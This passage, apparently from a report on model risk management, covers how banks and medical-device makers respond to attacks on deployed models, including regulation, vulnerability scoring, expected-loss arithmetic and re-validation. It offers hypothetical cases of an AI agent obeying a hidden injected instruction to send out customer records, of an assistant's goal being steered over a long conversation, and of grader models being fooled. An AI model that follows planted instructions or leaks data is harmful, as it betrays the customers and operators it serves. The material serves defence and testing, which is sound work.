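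In November 2026, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for evaluating AI systems, titled *Super Intelligence*, the US government's new name for AI. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure or misuse grow. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

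According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework covers deliberate attacks, including prompt injection, poisoning and model extraction, as well as procedures for suspending a system while critical operations continue. For agents, National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* mentions kill switches, tested fallbacks and limits on permissions. Reviewers may also need the authority and time to halt an action. The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

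An examiner looking at the bank's customer-service chatbot has a list of attacks to ask about, while one looking at its fraud classifier has only the general principles of April. This is a little odd, because thieves have a much stronger reason to attack the classifier. If the bank adds an agent that reads the classifier's scores and releases held payments, the new framework covers the agent. The bank could sensibly apply the same tests to the agent and the classifier.

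### Material change in Britain and Canada

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations for managing model risk in SS1/23, in force since May 2024. They apply to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA expects these firms to make a named senior manager responsible for the whole model-risk framework, and to have independent validators review models before use and revalidate them regularly.

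The PRA is more explicit than the US regulators about what should follow a bad result. If validators find a significant deficiency, or performance breaches a threshold the bank set earlier, the bank should allow the model only under strict controls or ban it for particular purposes. Under such a rule, the hypothetical bank could stop the classifier from clearing large payments without deciding whether the whole model had failed.

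Canada's regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), finished revising its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the revision takes effect in May 2027. The guideline covers AI models and treats decommissioning as a stage in a model's life, alongside development, review, deployment and monitoring. Under the guideline, institutions should tell a model's users that it is being withdrawn, keep the model and its documentation for a time, and watch for effects on anything that relied on it. For the bank, that might include a customer-service system that uses fraud scores to decide which callers need extra identity checks.

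Neither the PRA nor OSFI has a separate principle for deliberate attacks in its model-risk rules. A bank can still apply either set of rules to a vulnerability by treating it as a model deficiency, but a validator who has never worked in security may not make that connection.

Both regulators, like those in the US, leave each bank to decide how large a change must be to count as material and so require fresh validation or approval. A small change to a model's parameters can alter many decisions, so it is better to measure how many decisions differ between the two versions, and which customers they affect, than how much the parameters changed. A bank could also treat certain changes, including any retraining on attack examples, as material regardless of these measurements.

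Frequent retraining can let a model change substantially without being revalidated. Suppose the bank counts a change as material if it alters more than 1% of decisions, and each monthly retraining alters 0.8%. No single update requires validation, but after a year the classifier could differ from the last validated version on up to 9.6% of payments. Comparing each update with the last fully validated version, as well as with the previous month's, closes this loophole and makes slow poisoning easier to detect.

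A system can also change materially while its model stays the same. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) makes this point about agents, whose risk may change when a bank gives them more authority or access to customer data. An agent's risk should also change when a bank responds to a security finding by removing its permission to move money.

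### Medical devices

Software that helps to diagnose or treat patients may need fresh authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Seeking authorisation for every retraining would be slow, so in 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan.

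Under the FDA's final December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The method covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how the update will reach users. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later make those changes without a new submission, but it should not release an update that fails the agreed tests.

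The manufacturer of software that flags possible strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every six months on scans from new hospitals, provided that it still detects at least a stated share of strokes and raises no more than a stated number of false alarms. The manufacturer could also plan to retrain it against slightly altered images, with a test for each known method of altering them. The FDA wants planned changes to be specific enough to test, so the manufacturer could not write "retrain as necessary to resist future attacks". The plan would therefore speed up the response to a kind of attack the manufacturer had foreseen, but an unfamiliar one might still require a new submission.

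The FDA does not generally require a new submission for a change that only strengthens a device's cybersecurity and has no other effect on it. Correcting a file-handling bug would usually qualify, but retraining stroke-detection software probably would not, since it can change which strokes the software detects.

In FDA terms, a software update can be a recall, because a recall can mean correcting a device where it is as well as removing it. Whether an update counts as one depends on the risk to patients, according to the FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016). The manufacturer considers how easily someone could exploit the vulnerability and how badly a patient could be hurt, then judges whether the remaining risk is "controlled" (acceptably low) or "uncontrolled".

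If the risk is controlled, the manufacturer can treat a patch as a routine improvement and need not report it as a correction. If the risk is uncontrolled, it must normally report the correction or removal to the FDA. The guidance allows an exception if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm. To qualify, the manufacturer must tell customers, suggest compensating controls and have a plan for a fix within 30 days of learning about the vulnerability, then validate and distribute the fix within 60 days. It must also belong to an organisation that shares information about threats.

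Those deadlines suit flaws in conventional software better than weaknesses a model has learned. A manufacturer may be able to warn hospitals within 30 days and ask that a radiologist read every scan without waiting for the software's opinion. But 60 days may be too short to gather suitable scans, retrain the model and show that it still detects strokes. In that case, the manufacturer would have to report to the FDA and rely on the radiologists for longer, or withdraw the software.

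Banks could usefully follow the medical rules by agreeing on the tests for a defensive retraining before one is needed. They could also give customers a safer interim procedure, by a deadline that does not depend on the repair.

### Different deadlines and different powers

Security teams often work to deadlines of days. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered federal agencies to fix newly listed software flaws within two weeks by default if attackers were already exploiting them. A thorough model validation can take longer, because validators need to read the documentation, obtain data, run tests and debate the results with the developers. More staff would speed up some of this work, but not the wait for customers to report which payments were fraudulent.

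The two groups also have different powers. A security manager can usually disconnect an infected server without asking the finance department, but may have no authority to change how the bank decides which payments to hold. Validators can reject a new model but may not be on call at the weekend. If each group assumes the other is handling the finding, thieves can go on using their method.

Both teams have reasonable concerns. Delay costs money while an attack continues, but a hurriedly retrained model could block thousands of honest payments or miss kinds of fraud that the old version caught. Giving either team complete control would still leave the bank exposed to that team's mistakes.

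A single record of the finding solves part of this. The security register and the model inventory can remain separate, as long as the vulnerability has the same reference number in both and one person is responsible for it. The record should link to the affected version, the attack tests and every decision taken. Access needs some thought, because a full description of the attack would also show someone how to steal from the bank. Validators need those details, but most people who use the inventory don't.

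An emergency-change route lets the bank deploy a repair after a few essential tests and finish validation afterwards. SR 11-7 provided a good basis for this by allowing the staff who controlled model risk to grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, with limits on the model's use and deadlines for completing the work. The 2026 guidance keeps the limits but does not mention a deadline. A bank should still set one, because an emergency approval without an expiry date can become permanent if staff are too busy to finish the validation.

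The main objection to such a route is that people will use it for changes that are behind schedule, not urgent. Restricting it to attacks that are under way or that an independent tester has reproduced would help, as would reporting to senior managers how often each team uses it and how many of the resulting changes later fail full validation.

Somebody also needs the authority to switch the model off at any hour without calling a meeting. Many people can have this authority over an agent that sends emails, because a few hours without it do little harm, but nobody should switch off a fraud classifier until a tested fallback is ready. Restoring the model should require agreement from someone who did not build it.

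### The fraud classifier in practice

In this example, the bank's head of fraud operations owns the classifier and is responsible for both fraud losses and delayed payments. The model team reports to her. The head of model risk runs the validation team and does not report to her. Both heads report to the chief risk officer. A security manager is always on duty. The times below are illustrative, and a smaller bank might combine some of the roles.

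On Monday morning, the fraud analyst reports a series of thefts that the model scored just under the threshold. The duty security manager opens the shared record, confirms that the thefts are continuing and declares an emergency, but does not decide whether the model is sound. The inventory shows which version is running, what depends on it and who can stop it.

By lunchtime, the head of fraud operations has ordered a delay on payments that fit the pattern. The bank had approved this compensating control in advance, so she does not need the validators' consent. If she were unavailable, the duty manager could impose it. She decides against switching the classifier off because the fixed rules that would replace it miss more fraud and her staff could not review the extra payments. She records the reason and what would change her mind.

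On Tuesday and Wednesday, the model team reproduces the attack on a copy of the classifier. A validator checks the method and asks for evidence that the training data is clean. The head of model risk then confirms that the cause is evasion and records the finding in the inventory as a significant deficiency. If the cause had been poisoning, the security manager would have frozen the training data, and the next decision would have been which earlier version to trust.

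On Thursday, the head of fraud operations decides to retrain the classifier. This commits the model team's time but does not approve the retrained model. The head of model risk classifies the retraining as a material change because the team will add attack examples and may change decisions about honest customers. She and the validators write down the essential tests before seeing a candidate model, which makes it harder to lower the standard later.

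The new version is ready eight working days later. Validators run the essential tests, which include giving the bank's red team two days to devise a variation on the original attack. The results are acceptable, though not excellent. The head of model risk gives emergency approval for 30 days, provided that the classifier does not clear large payments by itself, the delay on suspicious payments stays in place, and the fraud team checks a random sample of cleared payments every day.

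She could have refused, and the head of fraud operations could then have appealed to the chief risk officer, who would have had one working day to decide. Without that limit, a refusal could delay the repair for as long as an ordinary validation takes. The model team can present evidence at either stage but has no vote, because it would be judging its own work.

During the 30 days, validators run the tests they had postponed, including a check on whether the new version delays some groups of customers more than others. If they finish and are satisfied, the head of model risk grants normal approval and may lift the conditions. If the 30 days run out first, the 30-day approval lapses. The bank must have chosen a replacement by then, which here would be the old classifier with the payment delays still in place.

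Finally, the head of fraud operations accepts the residual risk in writing and the security manager closes the record. Internal auditors later check whether everyone followed the procedure, but they do not repeat the validation. The Federal Reserve recommends this division of labour.

### Models the bank cannot retrain

Now suppose the bank bought its classifier from a supplier, which runs it on its own computers and sends back a score for each payment. The bank can neither retrain it nor inspect the training data. The supplier may have hundreds of other customers and its own view of what is urgent.

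A bank is responsible for how it uses a model bought from a supplier. The Federal Reserve expects banks to validate these models, learn what they can about the design and data, and monitor the results, even if the supplier keeps its code secret. National Law Review reports that the OCC takes much the same view of generative and agentic systems, and extends it to products that contain another company's model. A bank using such a product might depend on an AI developer with which it has no contract.

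The bank can do limited but worthwhile validation from outside by submitting disguised payments and looking at the scores, as a black-box attacker would, if its contract allows this. Some suppliers forbid security testing or limit the number of queries, so the bank should negotiate permission before signing. It should also ask for a test copy, because testing on the live system could trigger the supplier's alarms or, if the model learns from incoming payments, contaminate its training data.

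The supplier may also change the model without the bank noticing. Steptoe explains that validating a system once may not be enough if a third party can alter its behaviour. As a simple precaution, the bank can keep a fixed set of test payments, including known attacks, and submit it regularly. A sudden shift in the scores suggests an update and gives the bank grounds to re-validate. These tests will not reveal every change, so the bank also needs the supplier to announce changes.

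Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions and fail-over arrangements, and recommends change control for any expansion of an agent's access or autonomy. The bank's contract with the supplier should cover repairs, keeping the previous version, and how soon the supplier must report an attack on any of its customers. The bank also needs the right to delay an update while it runs its tests, or at least to run the old and new versions side by side.

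A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get all this, but it can still control how it uses the score. When the analyst reports the thefts, the head of fraud operations can delay suspicious payments, lower the threshold or stop relying on the score for large transfers, all without the supplier's help. Lowering the threshold catches more disguised fraud but also holds more honest payments, and thieves who can test payments against the bank's decisions may soon find the new threshold.

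The rest of the procedure is similar. The duty manager records the finding and also reports it to the supplier. The head of model risk asks for evidence that any repair works and repeats the attack herself. If the supplier denies the problem or cannot fix it by an agreed date, the head of fraud operations must decide whether the classifier, with the bank's own controls around it, is still better than the fallback. If it isn't, the bank should stop using the classifier, which is much easier if the bank has kept its fixed rules up to date and its contract lets it leave.

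## Criteria for choosing between the responses

The bank's head of fraud operations chose to delay suspicious payments and retrain the classifier because thieves were stealing money every day and the fixed rules would have missed more fraud. A different finding could call for a different response. An organisation with many findings also needs to judge them all by the same criteria, or the team that complains most will get its repair first.

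### What to weigh

The *access* an attack requires determines who can carry it out. Few thieves can use an attack that requires the model's parameters if the bank keeps those parameters secret, but almost any thief can use one that requires only a current account.

*Expected attempts* means how often people are likely to try the attack in a given period. This depends on access, motive and effort. A thief with a script that generates disguised payments will make far more attempts than one who has to design each payment by hand.

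*Harm per success* is what the organisation and its customers lose each time the attack works. Some harms add up, so 100 thefts cost about 100 times as much as one. Others happen mostly at the first success, such as when an attacker copies a customer database.

The *chance of detection* matters before and after an attack succeeds. Staff can block an attacker if they notice failed attempts, and may recover the money if they notice a theft quickly.

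*Where the flaw lies* limits which repairs can work. If it is in the training data, retraining on the same data will reproduce it. If it is in the parameters, the organisation can either change the model or work around the flaw. If it is in the surrounding system, as when an email assistant has permission to send anything to anyone, the organisation should change the system first and may not need to change the model.

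*Time to a fix* matters because losses continue in the meantime. A three-month repair may be worth making, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the model until the repair is ready.

How much an organisation loses by withdrawing a model depends on the *quality of the fallback*. The organisation should compare the fallback with the model on both ordinary work and resistance to the attack. Fixed rules offer no protection if the same disguised payments can get past them.

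*Ease of reversal* affects how much evidence a decision needs. The bank can remove an input filter in minutes if it blocks too many honest customers, so it can reasonably try one with little evidence. Withdrawal is harder to reverse if the bank has to hire and train 50 payment reviewers.

### Which combinations favour which response

No single criterion settles the choice. The table gives some common combinations, with the response that usually makes sense first and what should follow.

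| The finding | First response | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A published attack that needs access few people have, and no sign of use | Re-validation | Nothing more if the attack fails on this model; otherwise, a fresh decision |
| An attack in progress, with moderate harm per success and a weak fallback | Compensating control | Retraining, if the attack is likely to continue |
| A flaw in the parameters that a control cannot block without also blocking many honest users | Restricted use | Retraining and re-validation |
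| Corrupted training data, with a clean earlier version available | Rollback | Retraining on clean data |
| Excessive permissions or a software bug around the model | Correcting the surrounding system | Re-validation of the whole system |
| Severe, irreversible harm from one success, easy attempts and a sound fallback | Withdrawal | Return to use only after a repair and new tests |

Re-validation is a poor first response to an attack in progress because it leaves the attacker free to continue. The bank should first impose a control, then run the tests while that control is in place. Retraining is rarely a first response either, because it takes too long.

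The choice is hardest when an attack could cause severe harm and the fallback is poor. Suppose a hospital finds that someone could make its stroke-detection software miss strokes, but has too few radiologists to read every scan promptly without it. Withdrawing the software would remove that risk but delay some diagnoses. The hospital would probably do best to keep using the software to rank scans by urgency, stop anyone from treating a negative result as final, and restrict who can alter the images. It should also look for more radiologists so that it can withdraw the software later if necessary.

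### Decision trees

Security teams can already rank findings with Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which analysts answer a few questions about a flaw and follow a decision tree to a priority. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created SSVC in 2019 with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to the agency's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

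Different users have different trees. *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, from CERT/CC, the institute's centre for coordinating responses to security flaws, has the tree for organisations that run vulnerable software. Analysts decide whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the system is, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how badly it could affect people's safety and the organisation's essential work. The priorities are "defer", "scheduled", "out-of-cycle" (sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary) and "immediate". Only three of the 72 combinations of answers lead to "immediate", and all three involve active exploitation of a system open to the internet.

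For the bank's classifier, exploitation is active, although the definition also calls for credible public reporting, which may never exist for a flaw in a private model. Suppose the analysts rate the impact as low because the thefts degrade the bank's work without stopping it. The priority is then out-of-cycle if thieves can automate the attack, or scheduled if they have to disguise each payment by hand.

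This tree includes several of the criteria above. Analysts can rate a networked system's exposure as "controlled" only if defenders can detect the attack reliably and quickly enough to interrupt it. CERT/CC also says that a control can lower a finding's priority by changing one of the answers. One of its examples is fixing problems found in a test of the alternative business process, so a better fallback makes a flaw less urgent. Another is buying fraud insurance, which would protect the bank's accounts but do little for a customer whose savings disappear for a month.

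If a control lowers the priority to "defer", the organisation may not need the full repair when it becomes available. But active exploitation never leads to "defer" in this tree, so a filter alone cannot justify closing the bank's finding while thieves are still using their method.

When no repair exists, CERT/CC lists shutting down the service, adding controls or accepting the risk as options. Its decision tree helps determine how urgently to act, but not which of these options to choose. CERT/CC also warns that rolling back to an earlier version can bring back a flaw that a repair had removed.

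The answers depend partly on a team's appetite for risk. Under CERT/CC's *Tree Customization*, two teams can legitimately give the same flaw different priorities for this reason, provided each records its choice and applies it consistently. Agreeing on a decision tree before an incident has the same advantage as agreeing on triggers in advance.

### Deadlines from four questions

CISA now uses a similar tree to set deadlines. In June 2026, it revised its 2021 order and told federal agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The order binds only federal agencies, but CISA "strongly encourages" others to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA made the change partly because people are finding more flaws with AI and attackers are exploiting flaws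 quickly.

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out four questions. Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network? Can attackers automate the attack? Does it give them total or only partial control? The answers determine the deadline, which is three days, 14 days, 60 days or the next major upgrade. In some three-day cases, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

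If the bank used this table, the first question would mislead it, because a weakness in one bank's private model is unlikely to appear on a public list even while thieves are using it. If the bank answers "no", the deadline for an exposed system, an automated attack and partial control is 14 days. If it treats its own evidence of theft as equivalent to a listing, the deadline is three days. Counting that evidence is closer to the purpose of the question.

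Three days is long enough to impose a compensating control, but not to retrain and validate a fraud classifier.

### Severity scores

FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams, maintains the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. In version 4.0 (FIRST, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, 2023), a base score reflects how easily someone can exploit the flaw and the consequences if they do. Users can then adjust the score for current threats and their own systems.

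Many published CVSS scores are base scores only. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that base scores measure severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. The specification also leaves out money and the number of customers affected. These are most of what the bank wants to know, and it would have to add them itself.

CVSS also fits model attacks badly because it requires assessors to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly. This is sensible for software, where one person can publish an exploit and thousands can use it. For a model, however, it hides much of the difference between white-box and black-box attacks, and that difference may be the main reason the bank has not lost any money.

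OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, has adapted CVSS for AI agents as the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the latest version found to March 2026. Assessors start with the CVSS base score *C*. They then give the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten characteristics, including its autonomy, the power of its tools, its memory and how unpredictable its behaviour is. With *F* as the total, the score is

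AIVSS = [*C* + (10 − *C*) × (*F*/10) × *T*] × *M*.

*T* reflects how far attackers have developed the exploit. It is 0.5 for a theoretical flaw, 0.97 for a demonstrated one and 1 for one in active use. *M* is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goal over a long conversation, so that it gives inaccurate results. The base score is 2.1, which is low severity. Because the assistant scores 6.5 on the ten characteristics, the exploit has been demonstrated and the safeguards are weak, the final score rises to 7.1, which is high severity.

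This severity score, unlike most, helps organisations choose a response. When the agent's characteristics add much more to the total than the base score does, the advice is to reduce the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or to increase human oversight, before working on the underlying flaw. Organisations should also rescore the system after a material change, when new kinds of attack appear, and at regular reviews.

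But the scores deserve little weight. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier as a provisional value agreed by the framework's designers, which still needs checking against real deployments. Once the assessor accepts that the safeguards are strong, even a finding that would otherwise score 10 drops to 6.7, or medium severity. OWASP also warns against averaging scores or reading much into decimals. The scores rank findings, but the gap between 5 and 6 need not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. A bank therefore cannot multiply a score by a sum of money to estimate its losses. OWASP is working on SSVC trees for agents to use alongside the scores.

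### What both kinds of tool miss about probability

None of these tools has a place for the attack success rate, which may be 30% for one finding and 0.3% for another.

The SSVC tree for organisations that run software gives two findings the same priority if they have the same target, automated method and harm, even if their success rates differ. If thieves make 2,000 attempts a week and steal $500 each time they succeed, a 30% success rate costs $300,000 a week and a 0.3% rate costs $3,000. If the bank makes a partial repair that cuts the success rate from 30% to 5%, losses fall by five-sixths, but the priority does not change because thieves are still exploiting the classifier, the system is still exposed and the attack is still automated.

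CVSS's measure of attack complexity explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. A separate measure covers attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's control and may need repeating, but its only values are "none" and "present", so an attack that takes ten attempts could get the same value as one that takes ten million.

OWASP recognises the problem and asks assessors to think in terms of probability. But the formula treats unpredictability as a property of the agent that always raises the score. In the example above, a fully predictable assistant would score 6.3 instead of 7.1, no matter how often the attack worked. Yet predictability can help an attacker. The bank's classifier always gives the same payment the same score, so a thief who finds a disguise that works can keep using it until something changes.

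The guide to CISA's own tree comes closest to a solution, though it gives no calculation. CISA (2022) treats an attack's technical impact as partial if the attacker has only a low chance of total control, and defines "low" by whether the attacker can reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. This is the right test, because a 1% chance per attempt is low for someone who gets two tries and high for someone who gets a thousand.

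Under the same guide, analysts record how difficult a repair would be, including whether it would leave the system working less well than is normally acceptable, as can happen with retraining. But in CISA's tree this difficulty does not change the priority. That makes sense for deciding which flaw deserves attention first, but the bank also has to weigh the difficulty of the repair and any loss of performance when it decides what to do about the flaw.

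### Comparing expected losses

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the classifier saves the bank $400,000 a week compared with its fallback of fixed rules and human review, counting ordinary fraud, staff time and delays to honest customers, but not the disguised payments. Suppose also that 30% of disguised payments get past the classifier, that each of those costs $500, and that the fallback would stop them all.

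With *n* attempts a week, a success rate *p* and a harm *h* per success, the expected weekly loss is *n* × *p* × *h*. At 2,000 attempts, that is 2,000 × 0.3 × $500 = $300,000. The classifier is still worth $100,000 a week more than the fallback, so the bank should keep using it while it works on a repair. Withdrawal wins when the loss exceeds $400,000, which happens above

$400,000 / (0.3 × $500) ≈ 2,667 attempts a week.

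A filter that halves the success rate to 15% moves this point to about 5,333 attempts. At 2,000 attempts, it saves $150,000 a week. The bank should use the filter if it costs less than that, counting both running costs and the cost of annoying honest customers whose payments it blocks.

Now suppose that retraining costs $500,000 and cuts the success rate to 5%. Experiments would have to confirm that reduction. If they do, the weekly loss at 2,000 attempts falls from $300,000 to $50,000, and the saving of $250,000 a week covers the cost of retraining two weeks after release.

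The delay before release can matter more than the cost of retraining. If the team needs four weeks to build and check the new version, thieves take another $1.2 million in the meantime. The filter would halve that loss, saving $600,000, which is more than retraining costs. But a bank that already has the filter gains less from retraining, as long as the filter keeps working. Replacing the filter with the new classifier would cut the attack success rate from 15% to 5%, saving $100,000 a week, with a payback period of five weeks.

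Retraining may also make the classifier perform worse on ordinary inputs. If the new version saves $350,000 a week over the fallback instead of $400,000, the weekly gain from retraining without the filter drops to $200,000 and the payback takes two and a half weeks. The bank should count this loss for as long as it expects to use the new version.

If the fixed rules used as the fallback let through a share *q* of the disguised payments, withdrawing the classifier stops only a share *p* − *q* of them. With *q* at 10%, keeping the classifier costs less until there are $400,000 / (0.2 × $500) = 4,000 attempts a week. If the rules are as easy to fool as the classifier, no number of attempts justifies withdrawal on these grounds. The bank should therefore test the thieves' method on the rules before withdrawing the classifier.

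### When one success is enough

Expected loss works well for the fraud classifier because the harm is spread over many small thefts. It is less informative when one successful attack does nearly all the damage. Suppose the bank also has a customer-service agent, and a hidden instruction can make it send out a file of customer records. The first successful attack leaks the records, and later attacks add little harm.

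Here the bank needs the chance of at least one success in *k* tries. The chance that a single try fails is 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

An attack that succeeds on 1% of tries (*p* = 1%) has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against an agent that allows 100 tries (*k* = 100). To keep that chance below 5%, the bank would have to stop the attacker after five tries.

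Retraining that cuts an attack's success rate from 1% to 0.1% per attempt lowers the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from about 63% to about 10%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance is again about 63%. If each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing, this tenfold improvement may only delay a success. Limiting the number of attempts, or removing the agent's access to the targeted file, may therefore reduce the risk more than retraining.

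Detection can be added to the calculation. Suppose the bank notices each failed try with probability *d* and then blocks the attacker for good. Even with unlimited tries, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is only

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*].

With *p* = 1% and *d* = 10%, this is about 9%. If the bank notices only 1% of failures, this rises to about 50%. These figures assume that a blocked attacker cannot return under another name, so they hold only if opening new accounts is difficult.

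The simple formula assumes that tries are independent, which can make it overstate or understate the danger. Suppose half of all attackers use a method that succeeds 2% of the time and the other half use one that never works. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker chosen at random has only a 43% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, so the formula overstates the danger. It understates the danger if attackers learn from their failures, because each try then has a better chance than the one before. A bank facing patient attackers should treat understating the danger as the more serious error.

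Calculating the expected loss for the fraud classifier does not require assuming that attempts are independent. If 30% of attempts succeed on average, 2,000 attempts produce an average of 600 thefts either way. Dependence between attempts changes how much the number of thefts varies from week to week. When a gang finds a disguise that always works, hundreds of thefts can occur close together.

### How much depends on the forecast

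The least certain number in the fraud example is the forecast of 2,000 attempts a week. The savings figure comes from the bank's accounts, and a test can estimate the success rate, but the number of future attempts depends on decisions that thieves have not yet made. They may share a successful method or automate it, or they may give up once the bank adds a filter. SSVC does not help with this forecast. CISA states that its measure of exploitation describes the present and is not predictive.

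Even the current number is uncertain, because the bank may not learn about successful attempts until customers complain. An increase of one-third from 2,000 attempts would be enough to make withdrawal the better choice.

The table gives the classifier's weekly advantage over the fallback if the forecast is wrong. It uses the same invented numbers and leaves out the cost of the filter and the retraining.

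| Attempts a week | No change (30% succeed) | With filter (15%) | After retraining (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $325,000 | $362,500 | $387,500 |
| 2,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 4,000 | −$200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 8,000 | −$800,000 | −$200,000 | $200,000 |

Leaving the classifier unchanged relies on attempts staying near their present level. The filter protects the bank if attempts double but not if they quadruple. The retrained version remains better than the fallback up to 16,000 attempts a week, so the forecast hardly affects whether the bank would prefer it, but does affect whether retraining is worth the $500,000. At 500 attempts a week, retraining takes eight weeks to pay for itself, or 20 weeks if the filter is already in place, and the thieves may have stopped using this attack by then.

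For withdrawal, the bank can avoid much of the problem by counting successful thefts instead of attempts. At $500 each, 800 thefts a week cost $400,000, however many attempts were made. If customers report only half of the thefts within a week, the bank should withdraw the model at 400 reports. Megas and colleagues tell organisations to define this sort of trigger but don't suggest a value.

A trigger of this kind is most useful when withdrawal is quick and easy to reverse. Suppose the bank thinks there is an 80% chance of 1,500 attempts a week and a 20% chance of 6,000. The average is 2,400, which favours keeping the classifier, but at 6,000 attempts the bank would be $500,000 a week worse off than with the fallback. If it can switch to the fallback after one bad week, it can reasonably keep the classifier and watch the reports. If preparing the fallback takes two months, the same forecast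 is a reason to start preparing it now.

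## What re-testing a model can and cannot show

The bank decided to retrain its classifier based on a forecast that the attack success rate would fall from 30% to 5%. Only a test can confirm that forecast. A series of successful attacks would show that the retraining had failed, but a series of unsuccessful ones would be weaker evidence that it had worked, because the testers may not have been very good.

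### A procedure for re-validation

Validators should write down the pass marks before anyone runs a test. For the bank's classifier, they might require that the original disguise work on at most 5% of payments, that a skilled tester with two days and 500 attempts get at most 10% through, and that the new version hold at most 1.1% of honest payments, up from 1%. These figures are invented, and the right ones depend on what losses the bank can bear. The work then goes in this order:

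1. Reproduce the original attack on both the old version and the new one. If it no longer works on the old version, the testers have made a mistake somewhere, and a clean result on the new version means nothing.
2. Search for variants by changing the amounts, payees and timing. Use payments that the model team kept out of the retraining, since a model can learn particular examples without learning to resist the method.
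3. Attack adaptively. Give the testers a full description of the repair, show them the result of each attempt and let them revise the next one.
4. Check ordinary performance by running the same honest payments and ordinary frauds through both versions.
5. Compare the results with the pass marks. If the model misses one, the decision goes back to whoever ordered the repair.
6. Record the residual risk, including what the attackers knew, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and which kinds of attack nobody tried.

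The fourth step needs a large sample. If the classifier holds about 1% of honest payments, an estimate based on 10,000 honest payments will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the entire increase the validators allowed. Testing both versions on the same payments helps, because the team can focus on the few where the versions disagree.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a similar protocol for agents built on language models. The attacker knows the security policy, and testers measure how often attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still does compared with an undefended one, how often it asks a person for approval, and how much overhead the monitoring adds. An agent that asks for approval at every step might stop most attacks but be too tedious to use.

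Testers also need a strict definition of a successful attack. At the bank, a disguised payment should count only if it gets past the classifier and would still deliver money to the thief. With language models, testers often use a second model to grade the outputs. Attacks can fool that model too, so a person should check a sample of its grades.

### What a clean result means

Suppose the testers draw 300 disguised payments at random and the new classifier stops them all. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

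(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a model has no failures in 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 series of 300 tests would have no failures.

*Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and adds that zero events mean little unless the researchers looked thoroughly. Likewise, finding no successful attacks means little unless the testers searched thoroughly for them.

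Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm. At 2,000 attempts a week and $500 a theft, a 1% success rate would cost the bank at most $10,000 a week. For the customer-service agent, 1% is far too high because one leak is enough to cause the harm. To show that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of success, the bank would need an upper bound of about 0.05% per try, which takes roughly 5,850 tests with no successful attack.

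One success in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If 15 attacks succeed, the estimate is 5%, which matches the forecast, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. In the bank's calculation, that range means a weekly loss of between $30,000 and $80,000.

The formula requires independent tests. If the team tests ten near-copies of each of 30 payments, it has run 300 tests but may have learned little more than it would from 30, in which case the bound is closer to 10%.

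More seriously, the bound describes the average over whatever the testers sampled, and a thief does not choose disguises at random. If one disguise in 1,000 always works, a random set of 300 would include none of the working ones about 74% of the time, and the testers would then report a success rate below 1%. But a thief who finds one can use it on every payment, with a success rate of 100%.

Running more random tests improves the bank's chance of finding a rare disguise only slowly. The bank would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding a disguise that turns up once in 1,000 tests, and about three million for one that turns up once in a million. The thief may need far fewer attempts, because he can learn from each refusal what to change next. The procedure therefore includes an adaptive attack as well as a random sample.

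### Defences that passed weak tests

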